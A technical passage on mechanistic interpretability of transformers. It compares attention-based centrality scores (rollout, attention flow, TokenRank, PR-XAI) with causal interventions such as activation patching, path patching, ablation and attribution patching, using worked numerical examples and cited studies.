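Edin and colleagues identify this as a form of self-repair inside the softmax. In their example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Blocking either of the first two positions gives the other a weight of 1, and the output is still 1. Blocking both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Each of the first two positions therefore looks irrelevant when blocked alone, though together they determine the output.

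Gradients have the same blind spot. Let $e_j$ be the attention score of position $j$, $z$ the model's output and $g_j = \partial z / \partial a_j$ the sensitivity of the output to the attention weight. Differentiating through the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_j} = a_j \Big( g_j - \sum_k a_k g_k \Big).$$

The sum is a weighted average of the sensitivities. When every position with a substantial weight has about the same sensitivity, $g_j$ is close to the average and the gradient is close to zero, even if the positions matter a lot together. The small gradient hides the effect of anything that acts through the scores, such as the earlier heads that helped set them. $g_j$ itself is unaffected, so methods that multiply a weight by its own gradient, such as the product variants of Generalized Attention Flow and PR-XAI, avoid the problem at that edge.

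Edin and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by giving Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, a set of factual claims to verify. In cases where several positions contributed to a head's output, they ablated the two highest attention scores separately and together. Ablating both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. They estimated these effects at the head, without rerunning the rest of the model, so that other components could not compensate. The result therefore shows that edges can mask each other's effects when ablated one at a time, but not how much the final answers would have changed.

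### Patching between two runs

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another. It takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda set out as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one internal vector with the saved one.

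The vector can be the output of a head or a feed-forward network, or the residual stream at one position and layer. If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" back towards "Paris", the replaced vector carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

The usual measure is the logit difference. Logits are the model's scores for possible answers before it converts them into probabilities, and the logit difference is $LD = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$. The effect of the patch is $LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}$. Dividing it by the full gap between the two prompts gives the normalized recovery:

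$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run 2, the effect is 6 and the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean answer. Recovery can also be below 0 or above 1.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction denoising. The reverse, noising, puts a corrupted vector into a clean run to see whether the answer breaks. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it. The two can disagree completely when components depend on one another:

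| How two heads produce the answer | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|
| Both must work | Breaks the answer | Restores nothing |
| Either is enough | Changes nothing | Restores the answer |

Denoising a late component also restores the effects of the earlier components that fed into it. At the extreme, patching the residual stream at the output position after the last layer always gives a recovery of 1. Rollout also gives that node the maximum score, because the calculation starts there. A comparison that pools all layers would count this as agreement, so comparing positions within a layer is safer.

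### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Patching a head affects everything downstream of it. To find out whether one head influences another directly, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. It uses an original prompt and a new one in which three random names replace Mary and John:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the outputs of all the heads.
2. Prepare another run on the original prompt. Give the sending head its output from the new prompt, and freeze every other head at its original output.
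3. Carry out this run, letting the feed-forward networks and normalization steps recompute.
4. Record what would now arrive at the receiver, which can be another head's query, key or value or the final residual stream.
5. Run the original prompt once more with only the recorded input inserted at the receiver, and compute everything after it normally.

Freezing the other heads blocks every path through them, so the change in logit difference in the last run, averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs, measures the direct connection.

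Wang and colleagues applied this method starting from the output and working backwards. On the original sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. Three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers directly increased this gap. These "name movers" give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy whatever name they attend to. Two other heads reduced the gap.

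Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers select "Mary". Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four earlier heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. Patching these four connections shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". Because the four heads keep the name movers away from the repeated name, Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject. They also found heads even earlier in the model that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads.

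The S-inhibition heads influence the output by changing where later heads attend. A graph of attention weights leaves out this influence because the later weights are fixed inputs to the graph. Ablating the S-inhibition heads with all attention weights held fixed would also miss it, because the name movers would still attend to Mary.

Wang and colleagues also used ordinary activation patching to find out what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the subject's name and position were both reversed. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now had the higher logit. Reversing only the position gave −0.99, and reversing only the name gave 1.77. The heads therefore mainly pass on the repeated name's position, which zero ablation could not have separated from the name itself.

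### Which intervention tests which score

A fair test of a centrality score intervenes on the same kind of object that the score ranks.

| What the score ranks | Examples | Matching intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | Rollout, attention flow, PR-XAI | Removing or replacing the token |
| Positions at a given layer | TokenRank, inner nodes of the attention graph | Activation patching at that position and layer |
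| Edges | Attention weights, with or without gradients | Blocking the edge, or path patching |
| Heads | Scores that weight or rank heads | Head ablation |

The indirect-object circuit shows how a mismatch can mislead. Some of its heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", because an earlier head has copied information about the first "John" to that position. A score for positions at that layer could be right to rank "went" high. Replacing "went" with "drove" would probably change little, since the word itself hardly matters, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the score had failed. Patching the residual stream at "went" in that layer would instead test the information that the later heads read there.

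An attention edge joins two positions within one head, whereas path patching tests a connection between two heads. The S-inhibition heads and the name movers, for example, both work at the last position, so in an attention graph their connection is only part of the edge from that position to itself. Edge blocking is the right test for a single attention weight, and path patching is the right test for a score that ranks connections between heads.

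Measured effects can also be negative, as with the two heads that work against the right answer. Centrality scores built from attention weights cannot be negative, so they can at best predict the size of an effect. Comparing them with signed effects would count a harmful head as an error even when centrality correctly identified it as influential.

### How the set-up changes the result

An intervention can put the model in a state it never meets in training. Zhang and Nanda found evidence that random noise does this, damaging the mechanism as well as removing information. On normal sentences, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After they added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda swapped that "John" for "Mary" instead, the heads attended normally to the name that was now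 correct. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04) but only half of it after noise (0.49).

The way an input is damaged can change conclusions about which parts of a model matter. When GPT-2 XL was tested on questions of fact, adding noise made feed-forward networks in the early to middle layers appear especially important, with a peak effect two to five times as high as when words were swapped. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible because noise can give layers unusual inputs, a concern they extend to ablation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, lists zero ablation as the option when there is no contrasting pair of texts.

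Patching with a contrasting prompt finds only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognize that the answer should be a country, since both prompts require those equally. In the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

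The result also depends on the metric. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities also cannot fall below zero, which can hide harmful components. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two harmful heads stood out when measured by logit difference but not when measured by probability.

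The logit difference can also mislead, because a corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, and a patch that only damages the model can narrow the gap and look like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately, but they still trust this metric most.

### Self-repair and backup heads

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had compensated for the loss, and the harmful heads had become less harmful, with one of them now helping. Wang and colleagues named eight of the replacements backup name movers. They suspect this compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

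The feed-forward networks behaved similarly. Removing any one of them after the first layer left the model able to do the task, but removing them all made it fail.

Compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that after a component is ablated, its backups restore about 70 percent of what it added to the logits. The remaining 30 percent effect may still be visible, but it understates the component's normal contribution by a factor of about three. Normalization can also contribute to self-repair, since it rescales what remains in the residual stream after an ablation.

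Ablating a component can leave the output unchanged either because a later component was already cancelling its contribution or because a later component replaces that contribution once it is gone. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates both cases with a small model. A component outputs $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the result is $y = x + f$. In one version, $f$ is always $-x$, so $y$ is always 0 and the first component never influences it. In the other version, $f$ is 0 when $x$ is intact and $u$ when $x$ is missing, so $y$ is always $u$, even though the first component normally supplies all of it.

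Path patching to the output can show part of a model's reliance on a head, because it measures the head's direct contribution while the other heads stay frozen. Removing components in groups can reveal the rest, but there are too many groups to test them all, because even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked their circuit. With every head outside it ablated, the circuit still produced 87 percent of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit came even closer to the full model, although it left out backup and harmful heads that the model uses. To test whether their circuit was complete, they removed the same heads from it and from the full model, expecting equal effects. Removing random groups of heads did affect both equally, but a search for the worst case found groups whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart,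 which is 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit, though detailed, is therefore an incomplete account of what the model relies on.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a new run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass that computes gradients:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})^{\top}\, \nabla_{h} M ,$$

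where $h$ is the internal vector, $M$ is the metric and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The formula assumes that the metric changes along a straight line as one vector turns into the other. Softmax, normalization and feed-forward networks all bend that line.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the estimates with the results of real patching in two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for instance by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the attention output of selected layers. The Spearman correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.097 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from no agreement.

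Much of the mismatch between estimated and real patching effects in π0.5 came from the swapped directions, where the estimates predicted the largest positive effect of any alteration but real patching gave a negative one. Without those cases the correlation rose to 0.251, which is still weak. The mismatch was worst in early layers, so Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between the patch and the output. These models control robots, so the figures don't carry over directly to language models, but they show that good agreement in one transformer doesn't guarantee it in another. A researcher who uses attribution patching as the standard should first check a sample of its estimates against real patching in the same model.

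### A standard for judging graph scores

The best available standard for measuring reliance is to actually rerun the model with a matching intervention, using a replacement that could occur in normal use and a continuous metric such as the logit difference. The test should include both removal and recovery, because each can miss components that the other finds.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, show what such a test can look like. They varied how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured how much this shifted the preference of Pythia-410M, a small language model, between two answers. If the shift is $\Delta$ normally, $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ after ablating a set of heads, and $\Gamma$ when patching those heads tries to reproduce it, then

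$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}.$$

For one ordering of the symbols, 12 selected heads scored 0.655 on removal and 0.765 on recovery. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer scored 0.043 and 0.075. This comparison is needed because damaging any part of a model may change its output, so an effect of 0.1 could otherwise be mistaken for evidence that the model relies on the selected heads.

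A large effect that clearly exceeds such a control is good evidence of reliance, at least for the contrast tested. A small effect is much weaker evidence against reliance, since backups, duplicated content or a poorly chosen contrast could each produce one. Effect sizes are also rough, because backups can shrink an effect to a third of its size, and switching the corruption method changed a peak by a factor of two to five. These figures come from a few tasks in fairly small models, so they are not general error bars, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences in rank.

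Researchers can estimate how much a ranking depends on the choice of replacement or contrast by repeating the intervention with a second reasonable choice and correlating the two rankings. If a centrality score correlates at 0.5 with one of the rankings, that is about as high as can be expected when the two rankings correlate at only 0.6, but well short of it when they correlate at 0.95.

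## When a sum over attention paths equals a causal effect

Rollout scores a token by multiplying the attention weights along each path from the token to the output, then adding up the products. In one simple kind of network, this sum is exactly proportional to the token's causal effect. Real transformers differ from this network in several ways, and each difference can break that proportionality.

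### A network in which rollout is exact

Suppose each position holds a single number instead of a vector, and each layer only adds the attention-weighted sum of the numbers below it:

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(\ell-1)} + W_\ell\, x^{(\ell-1)} = (I + W_\ell)\, x^{(\ell-1)} .$$

Abnar and Zuidema derived rollout from this picture of a layer. Suppose also that the attention weights stay the same whatever the input. After $L$ layers,

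$$x^{(L)} = (I + W_L) \cdots (I + W_1)\, x^{(0)} = 2^L R\, x^{(0)},$$

because each matrix in the rollout product $R$ is half of $I + W$. Raising token $j$'s number by 1 therefore raises the output at position $i$ by $2^L R_{ij}$. The factor $2^L$ is the same for every token, so rollout gets both the ranking and the proportions right.

In the three-token example, which has two layers, the factor is 4. The rollout scores of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 for c, a and b correspond to effects on c of 1.44, 1.32 and 1.24. If every token starts at 1, c ends at 4. If a starts at 0 instead, c ends at 2.68, which is 1.32 lower.

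The result extends to vectors if the heads copy content unchanged. Removing a token has an effect of $2^L R_{ij} x_j$, which depends on the token's content as well as its routes. If b starts at 2 and the others at 1, removing b lowers the output by 2.48, the largest drop of the three, although b has the lowest rollout score. The equal shares for attention and the residual stream also depend on averaging the heads, as rollout does. A real layer adds up the heads' outputs instead. Eight heads that all copied content unchanged would add eight times the average, so the correct shares would be one ninth for the residual stream and eight ninths for attention.

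### Changing the strength or sign of a layer

Now let layer 2 add $g$ times its attention-weighted sum, and leave layer 1 as it was. The number $g$ stands for what a head does to the content it copies, which the attention weights do not record. The final value at c is

$$(1.2 + 0.24g)\,x_c + (0.6 + 0.72g)\,x_a + (0.2 + 1.04g)\,x_b .$$

In each bracket, the first term is what c already holds after layer 1, and the second is what layer 2 brings in.

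| $g$ | Effect of c | Effect of a | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.68 | 2.04 | 2.28 |
| 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| −0.5 | 1.08 | 0.24 | −0.32 |
| −1 | 0.96 | −0.12 | −0.84 |

The attention weights are the same in every row, so rollout, attention flow and any other method that uses only those weights give the same scores in every row. With $g = -1$, layer 2 subtracts what it copies. Token b then matters seven times as much as a, although rollout ranks a slightly higher. Token a has little effect because its routes to c nearly cancel. Layer 1 adds 0.6 of a's content to c, and layer 2 subtracts 0.72 of it.

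Even when $g$ is positive, the ranking of the three effects can be the reverse of rollout's. This happens above $g = 1.25$, where the effects are equal. For positive $g$, a simple fix is to give attention a share of $g/(1+g)$ and the residual stream $1/(1+g)$. No such fix exists for $g = -1$, because the rows of $I - W$ sum to zero and cannot be turned into proportions. Weighting attention by the length of the copied vector would account for the size of $g$ but not its sign.

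### What breaks the equality in a real transformer

In a real model, $g$ becomes a matrix, and each head has its own. If the attention weights stay fixed and the network has no feed-forward layers or normalization, the effect of token $j$ on position $i$ is still a sum over routes:

$$\frac{\partial x_i^{(L)}}{\partial x_j^{(0)}} = \sum_{p} \Big( \prod_{e \in p} a_e \Big) M_p .$$

Here $p$ runs over every route from $i$ down to $j$, and routes that use different heads count separately. $a_e$ is the attention weight on edge $e$, or 1 where the route follows the residual stream. $M_p$ is the product of the matrices that transform the content along the route. Rollout treats $M_p$ as if it were the same for all routes.

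The matrices can shrink, stretch, reverse or rotate a vector. Rotation matters because the model's final step uses only certain directions. If a head rotates a token's vector so that it is at right angles to the direction that separates "singular" from "plural", the token contributes nothing to that choice along this path, however large its attention weight. Two quarter turns in the same plane reverse the vector, so two heads can together change the sign of a contribution even if neither does so alone.

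Attention itself also changes when the input does. If a head outputs $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, a small change to the input alters it by

$$do = \sum_j a_j\, dv_j + \sum_j v_j\, da_j .$$

Rollout tracks only the first sum, the change in content. Suppose a head copies +1 from one position and −1 from another, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so it outputs 0.8. If an earlier token changes the head's query and the two weights swap, the output becomes −0.8. That token has moved the output by 1.6 without adding any content. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work through the second sum, the change in attention weights.

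Feed-forward layers add thresholds and ceilings. In the exact network with every token at 1, c ends at 4. If a unit then outputs only the excess over 3, the output is 1, and removing any one of the three tokens reduces it to 0, so all three have the same effect. If the unit instead passes on its input up to a maximum of 2, removing any single token has no effect, because the input is still at least 2.56 and the output stays at 2. In both cases, rollout's ranking doesn't predict the effects of removing single tokens.

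Normalization rescales each vector to a standard size, so removing one token's contribution enlarges the others. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). Suppose one token supplied the entire second coordinate. Without that token, the vector is (3, 0), which normalizes to (1, 0). The first coordinate rises from 0.6 to 1, even though the token contributed nothing to it.

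### Path sums as upper bounds

A weaker result holds more widely. Cancellation can only reduce a sum, so a sum over routes that ignores signs can set a limit on how large an effect can be. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved a limit of this kind for models with a causal mask:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert \;\le\; C \sum_{\text{routes}}\; \prod_{\text{steps}} \bar{a}_{kj}, \qquad \bar{a}_{kj} = \frac{a_{kj}}{\beta} + \delta_{kj} .$$

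The left side is the sensitivity of the last position's final vector $y_n$ to the input vector $v_i$. On the right, $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 when a route stays at the same position and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is a constant that replaces normalization, and $C$ is the same for all tokens. Apart from these constants, the right side is a rollout score that weights the residual stream differently.

In the three-token network, the effects at $g = 1$ are upper limits on the effect sizes for every $g$ between −1 and 1. At $g = -1$, the effect sizes are 0.96, 0.12 and 0.84, below their limits of 1.44, 1.32 and 1.24. Token a's effect is smaller than its limit by a factor of 11, and token c's by a factor of only 1.5, so the limits do not determine the ranking. A small path sum can rule out a large effect, but a token with a large path sum may have no effect.

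Even ruling out an effect requires a reasonably small $C$. With $g = 2$, token b has an effect of 2.28, so $C$ must be at least 1.84 to cover it. In a deep model, $C$ must cover the combined amplification of all the layers, so the limit may be too loose to exclude anything.

The inequality also assumes that attention doesn't depend on the input, so a token that acts by redirecting attention could have an effect larger than the limit. Barbero and colleagues describe this assumption as a simplification that their analysis could do without, though the formula would be more complicated.

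The paper links the inequality to a failure in Gemini 1.5, a language model from 2024. The researchers asked the model for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, and for the first digit of a string that began with a zero. The model had more trouble with the last digit, and was already wrongly answering "one" at about 300 digits. The inequality could explain this, since under a causal mask the last token has only one route to the output and earlier tokens have many. But the experiment did not measure Gemini's attention weights, and the paper gives another possible cause, which is that the final vectors for long, repetitive texts can become too similar for the computer's number format to distinguish. The failure is therefore consistent with the inequality but is a weak test of it.

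Biccari and colleagues prove a similar limit for Shapley values. They write the model's output as a linear part plus a remainder,

$$f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i (Rx)_i + e(x),$$

and show that if the inputs are independent with a mean of zero and $R$ does not depend on them, then

$$I_j \le \beta^{+} s_j\, \mathbb{E}|X_j| + 2 \lVert e \rVert_\infty .$$

$I_j$ is the average size of input $j$'s Shapley value, $s_j$ is the sum of column $j$ of the rollout matrix, $\beta^{+}$ is the largest of the $|\beta_i|$, and $\lVert e \rVert_\infty$ is the largest possible size of the remainder. This limit is also one-sided. When the coefficients $\beta_i$ have different signs, an input with a large column sum may contribute almost nothing.

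Biccari and colleagues compared rollout with gradient-based estimates of Shapley values in their age-prediction models. On average, the two methods shared 50 to 78 percent of their six highest-ranked measurements, depending on the model's depth, compared with about 8 percent for two random selections of six from 72. Yet the Spearman correlation over all 72 measurements was close to zero, so rollout was no guide to the order of the rest. Biccari and colleagues do not use their inequality to explain the overlap, because its proof assumes independence and blood measurements are correlated.

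### When every output gets the same explanation

In the same models, the rows of the rollout matrix became almost identical as the number of layers grew. A theorem in the paper describes what remains. Let $\kappa$ be half the summed absolute gap between the two least similar rows, and let $v$ be the average of all the rows. With $d$ tokens, the summed absolute gap between any row and $v$ is at most

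$$2\,\frac{d-1}{d}\,\kappa .$$

With 11 layers, $\kappa$ was 0.00076, so no row differed from the average by more than 0.0015 in total. Token $j$'s score is then practically $v_j$, whichever position is being explained. If a model fills one blank in a text with "Paris" and another with "Rome", a collapsed rollout gives the same list of important tokens for both.

The collapse comes from repeated averaging. Biccari and colleagues show that

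$$\kappa(R) \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1 + \kappa(W_\ell)}{2} .$$

A layer in which all positions attend alike has $\kappa(W) = 0$ and at least halves the gap, but it can do little better because rollout assigns half of each row to the position's own content. With 72 tokens, the factor for a single layer cannot fall below 0.493. If two groups of positions instead attend almost entirely within their own group, $\kappa(W)$ is close to 1 and the gap between the groups hardly shrinks. Depth alone therefore does not guarantee a collapse, and the gap could persist for many layers in a text with well-separated parts.

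A model's own vectors can stay distinct even when its rollout collapses. In the exact network, identical rows would give every position the same final number, so the model would make the same prediction everywhere. If the model fills two blanks differently, something that rollout leaves out must be keeping their vectors apart. For example, a layer with $g = -1$ and even attention subtracts the average from every position, which removes what the positions have in common and leaves the differences between them unchanged. In rollout, the same layer halves those differences.

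The accuracy of the age-prediction models doesn't show whether their vectors collapsed, because these models average the final vectors of all positions before predicting an age, so their predictions don't require the positions to differ. The proportion of variance they explained stayed between 0.686 and 0.698 from 3 to 20 layers, while $\kappa$ fell by a factor of about 100,000.

If all the layers had the same attention matrix, the common row would be the stationary vector of that matrix, provided it is unique. This is the score that Erel and colleagues call TokenRank, so TokenRank also has a network in which it is exact: a very deep stack of identical averaging layers. The same system occurs in the study of social networks, as a model of people who repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of other people's. Masuda, Kawamura and Kori (2009), in *Analysis of relative influence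 of nodes in directed networks*, define the influence $v_i$ of a node by

$$v_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} v_j}{k_i},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength with which $i$ affects $j$ and $k_i$ is the total strength of the effects on $i$. It equals the weight of a person's initial opinion in the final consensus. For an attention matrix, $k_i$ is 1 and the equation is the one that defines TokenRank. Repeating layer 1 of the three-token example indefinitely gives a consensus of $0.67x_a + 0.33x_b$, and c's initial value has no effect.

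Influence of this kind can depend on a node's place in the whole network, which a sum of the node's own connections can miss. Masuda and colleagues give the example of a chain in which each forward link has strength 1 and each backward link has a small strength $\varepsilon$. Every node except the two at the ends has the same balance of outgoing and incoming strength, yet influence falls by a factor of $\varepsilon$ at each step along the chain. A centrality score that uses the whole graph can therefore be much better than a local count when its assumptions match the system, but TokenRank's assumptions do not match a transformer.

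### Katz centrality and the effect of removing a node

Katz centrality is exact in networks with feedback. Suppose each node's value is an outside input $u_i$ plus a fraction $a$ of the influences from its neighbours, recorded in a matrix $G$. Once the values settle,

$$x = u + aGx, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = (I - aG)^{-1}u = u + aGu + a^2G^2u + \cdots$$

If $a$ is small enough, the matrix $M = (I - aG)^{-1}$ equals the convergent series $I + aG + a^2G^2 + \cdots$, whose terms cover routes of length 0, 1, 2 and so on. Entry $m_{ij}$ is the total effect on node $i$ of raising $u_j$ by 1, through every route, including those with cycles. Adding up a node's entries in $M$ gives its Katz centrality, apart from a constant.

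Rollout is a special case. If $G$ contains all the nodes of the attention graph, with residual shares included and $a = 1$, every edge leads one layer down, so the series stops after $L$ steps. The part of $M$ that links the top layer to the input is the rollout matrix.

Katz centrality measures the effect of changing a node's input while the network stays intact. Removing the node is a different intervention, because it also cuts the routes between other nodes that pass through it. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, worked out the difference for an economic model in which people put in more effort when their contacts do. In equilibrium, each person's effort is proportional to their centrality $b_i = \sum_j m_{ij}$. But the person whose removal lowers total effort the most is the one with the highest value of

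$$c_i = \frac{b_i^2}{m_{ii}} .$$

One factor of $b_i$ accounts for the routes that lead to the person and the other for the routes that lead away. Dividing by $m_{ii}$ corrects for routes that pass through the same person more than once.

Their example has 11 people. Person 1 connects two groups of five and has two contacts in each. Within each group, everyone knows everyone else.

| Person | Centrality, $a = 0.1$ | Loss if removed, $a = 0.1$ | Centrality, $a = 0.2$ | Loss if removed, $a = 0.2$ |
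|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| A contact of person 1 | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Anyone else | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

Person 1's contacts have the highest centrality in both cases, since they have five links each and person 1 has four. With $a = 0.2$, however, removing person 1 reduces total centrality the most, from 91.67 to 50, because it disconnects the two groups and leaves everyone else with a centrality of 5. With $a = 0.1$, long routes count for less, and removing one of the contacts reduces the total the most. A centrality ranking can therefore misidentify whose removal would have the largest effect, even when it describes equilibrium behaviour exactly.

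For one-way influences, Ballester and colleagues replace one factor of $b_i$ with the sum of the entries $m_{ji}$, which cover the routes in the opposite direction. In rollout's graph, no route returns to its starting point, so $m_{ii}$ is 1, and the routes from any node down to the input have a total weight of 1. If every input token holds 1, removing an inner node changes the output by exactly the node's rollout score, apart from the constant factor. In the three-token example, removing b's node between the layers lowers c's final value by 30 percent, which matches b's weight of 0.3 in the rollout matrix for layer 2. Centrality and the effect of removal agree here only under all the conditions that make rollout exact.

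Even in a linear network, when nodes share routes, adding their individual scores does not give the effect of removing them together. Removing the input token b lowers the total by 31 percent and removing b's node between the layers lowers it by 30 percent, but removing both lowers it by only 37 percent, because routes that carry 24 percent of the total pass through both. Similarly, in the economic example with $a = 0.2$, person 1 is the most damaging individual to remove, but the most damaging pair is persons 2 and 7.

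### Random walks on a two-way graph

On the two-way graph of PR-XAI, the PageRank method of Azarkhalili and colleagues, a walker who never jumps spends time at each node in proportion to the total weight of its edges, so the relative scores of the input tokens depend on layer 1 alone. The proof is short. Let $w_{ij} = w_{ji}$ be the weight between nodes $i$ and $j$, let $s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$ be the total at node $i$, and let $S$ be the sum of all the $s_i$. The walker moves from $i$ to $j$ with probability $w_{ij}/s_i$. If the walker is at each node $i$ with probability $s_i/S$, the probability of being at $j$ one step later is

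$$\sum_i \frac{s_i}{S} \cdot \frac{w_{ij}}{s_i} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i w_{ij} = \frac{s_j}{S} .$$

A step of the random walk leaves these probabilities unchanged, and on a connected graph they are the only ones with this property. *Spectral centrality measures in complex networks* (2008) gives the result for unweighted graphs, where the time the walker spends at a node is proportional to the node's number of links.

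This assumes the matrix described in the paper's text. With the matrix in its pseudocode, every node would get the same score even with evenly spread jumps. But Azarkhalili and colleagues report results that distinguish tokens, and they used NetworkX, a software package that treats rows as outgoing edges, so they presumably computed the random walk.

Jumps complicate the answer. *PageRank beyond the Web* (2014) notes that with jumps there is no longer a simple formula, and *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs* (2012) proves that PageRank is exactly proportional to the number of links only if the jumps themselves land in that proportion. The departure is limited, though. According to *Power-law hypothesis for PageRank on undirected graphs* (2024), a node's PageRank, scaled so that the average is 1, can never exceed its number of links, and in some families of graphs it approaches a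 mixture of the two distributions. For $N$ nodes with $\alpha = 0.85$ and even jumps, the mixture is

$$x_i \approx \frac{0.15}{N} + 0.85\,\frac{s_i}{S} .$$

The three-token example shows how little the later layer then matters. PR-XAI also needs layer 2 weights for a and b, so we set them to their layer 1 values. We then swap c's layer 2 weights on a and b, so that c attends to a with a weight of 0.6 and to b with 0.2. The table compares PR-XAI's attention-only scores with the true effects in the exact network.

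| | c | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on c, original weights | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| Effect on c, switched weights | 1.44 | 1.88 | 0.68 |
| PR-XAI, original weights | 0.125 | 0.548 | 0.326 |
| PR-XAI, switched weights | 0.125 | 0.547 | 0.328 |

The switch raises a's effect by 42 percent and almost halves b's, but the scores change by at most 0.002, and in the wrong direction. The mixture formula predicts scores of 0.12, 0.55 and 0.33 in both cases.

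The gradient variants don't have this problem, because the gradient with respect to a layer 1 weight already takes the later layers into account. But the same derivation applies to them. Without jumps, and on a connected graph, the variant PR-AG ranks input tokens by a sum over layer 1. It takes the positive part of attention times gradient, averages it over heads, and adds it up over the positions that attend to the token. This sum needs no graph algorithm, but Azarkhalili and colleagues do not include it in their comparison.

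Influence can differ from PageRank even in a system that really is two-way. In the consensus model of Masuda and colleagues, every node of an undirected network has the same influence, although its PageRank increases with its number of links.

### What the Shapley result guarantees

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend attention flow because it has the guarantees of a Shapley value, such as a score of zero for a token that never changes the payoff. They suggest using this guarantee to interpret models, reasoning that if a token has no flow in one layer but some in the layer below, the model must have finished extracting the token's information about the answer by the higher layer. But the payoff here is flow, so a score of zero does not guarantee that the token has no effect on the model's answer.

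The three-token network provides a counterexample. When $g = -5/6$, the two terms in a's bracket cancel, so a has no effect on c, whatever the other tokens contain. If the payoff were the model's output, a's Shapley value would be zero. But a's attention flow is still 0.6, tied with c's for the highest of the three.

Shapley values computed on the output itself would give the right answer here. In a linear network, a token adds the same amount to the output whichever other tokens are present, so its Shapley value equals its effect. If every token holds 1 and a missing token counts as 0, the Shapley values for $g = -1$ are 0.96, −0.12 and −0.84, the same as the effects of removing one token at a time.

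This contradicts another of Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's results, that the effects of removing single tokens can be Shapley values only in degenerate cases. Their proof splits a token's Shapley value into one part from the cases where the token joins last, which correspond to removing it alone, and another from all other cases. They conclude that the Shapley value must differ from the removal effect if the second part is not zero. But the two values are equal whenever a token adds the same amount to every set it joins, as it does in their flow game.

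Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument against attention weights, which they extend to rollout, is also limited to one kind of payoff. They assume a payoff based on the attention that tokens give out, with the weights redistributed when a token is absent. The argument does not cover a payoff that simply adds up rollout scores.

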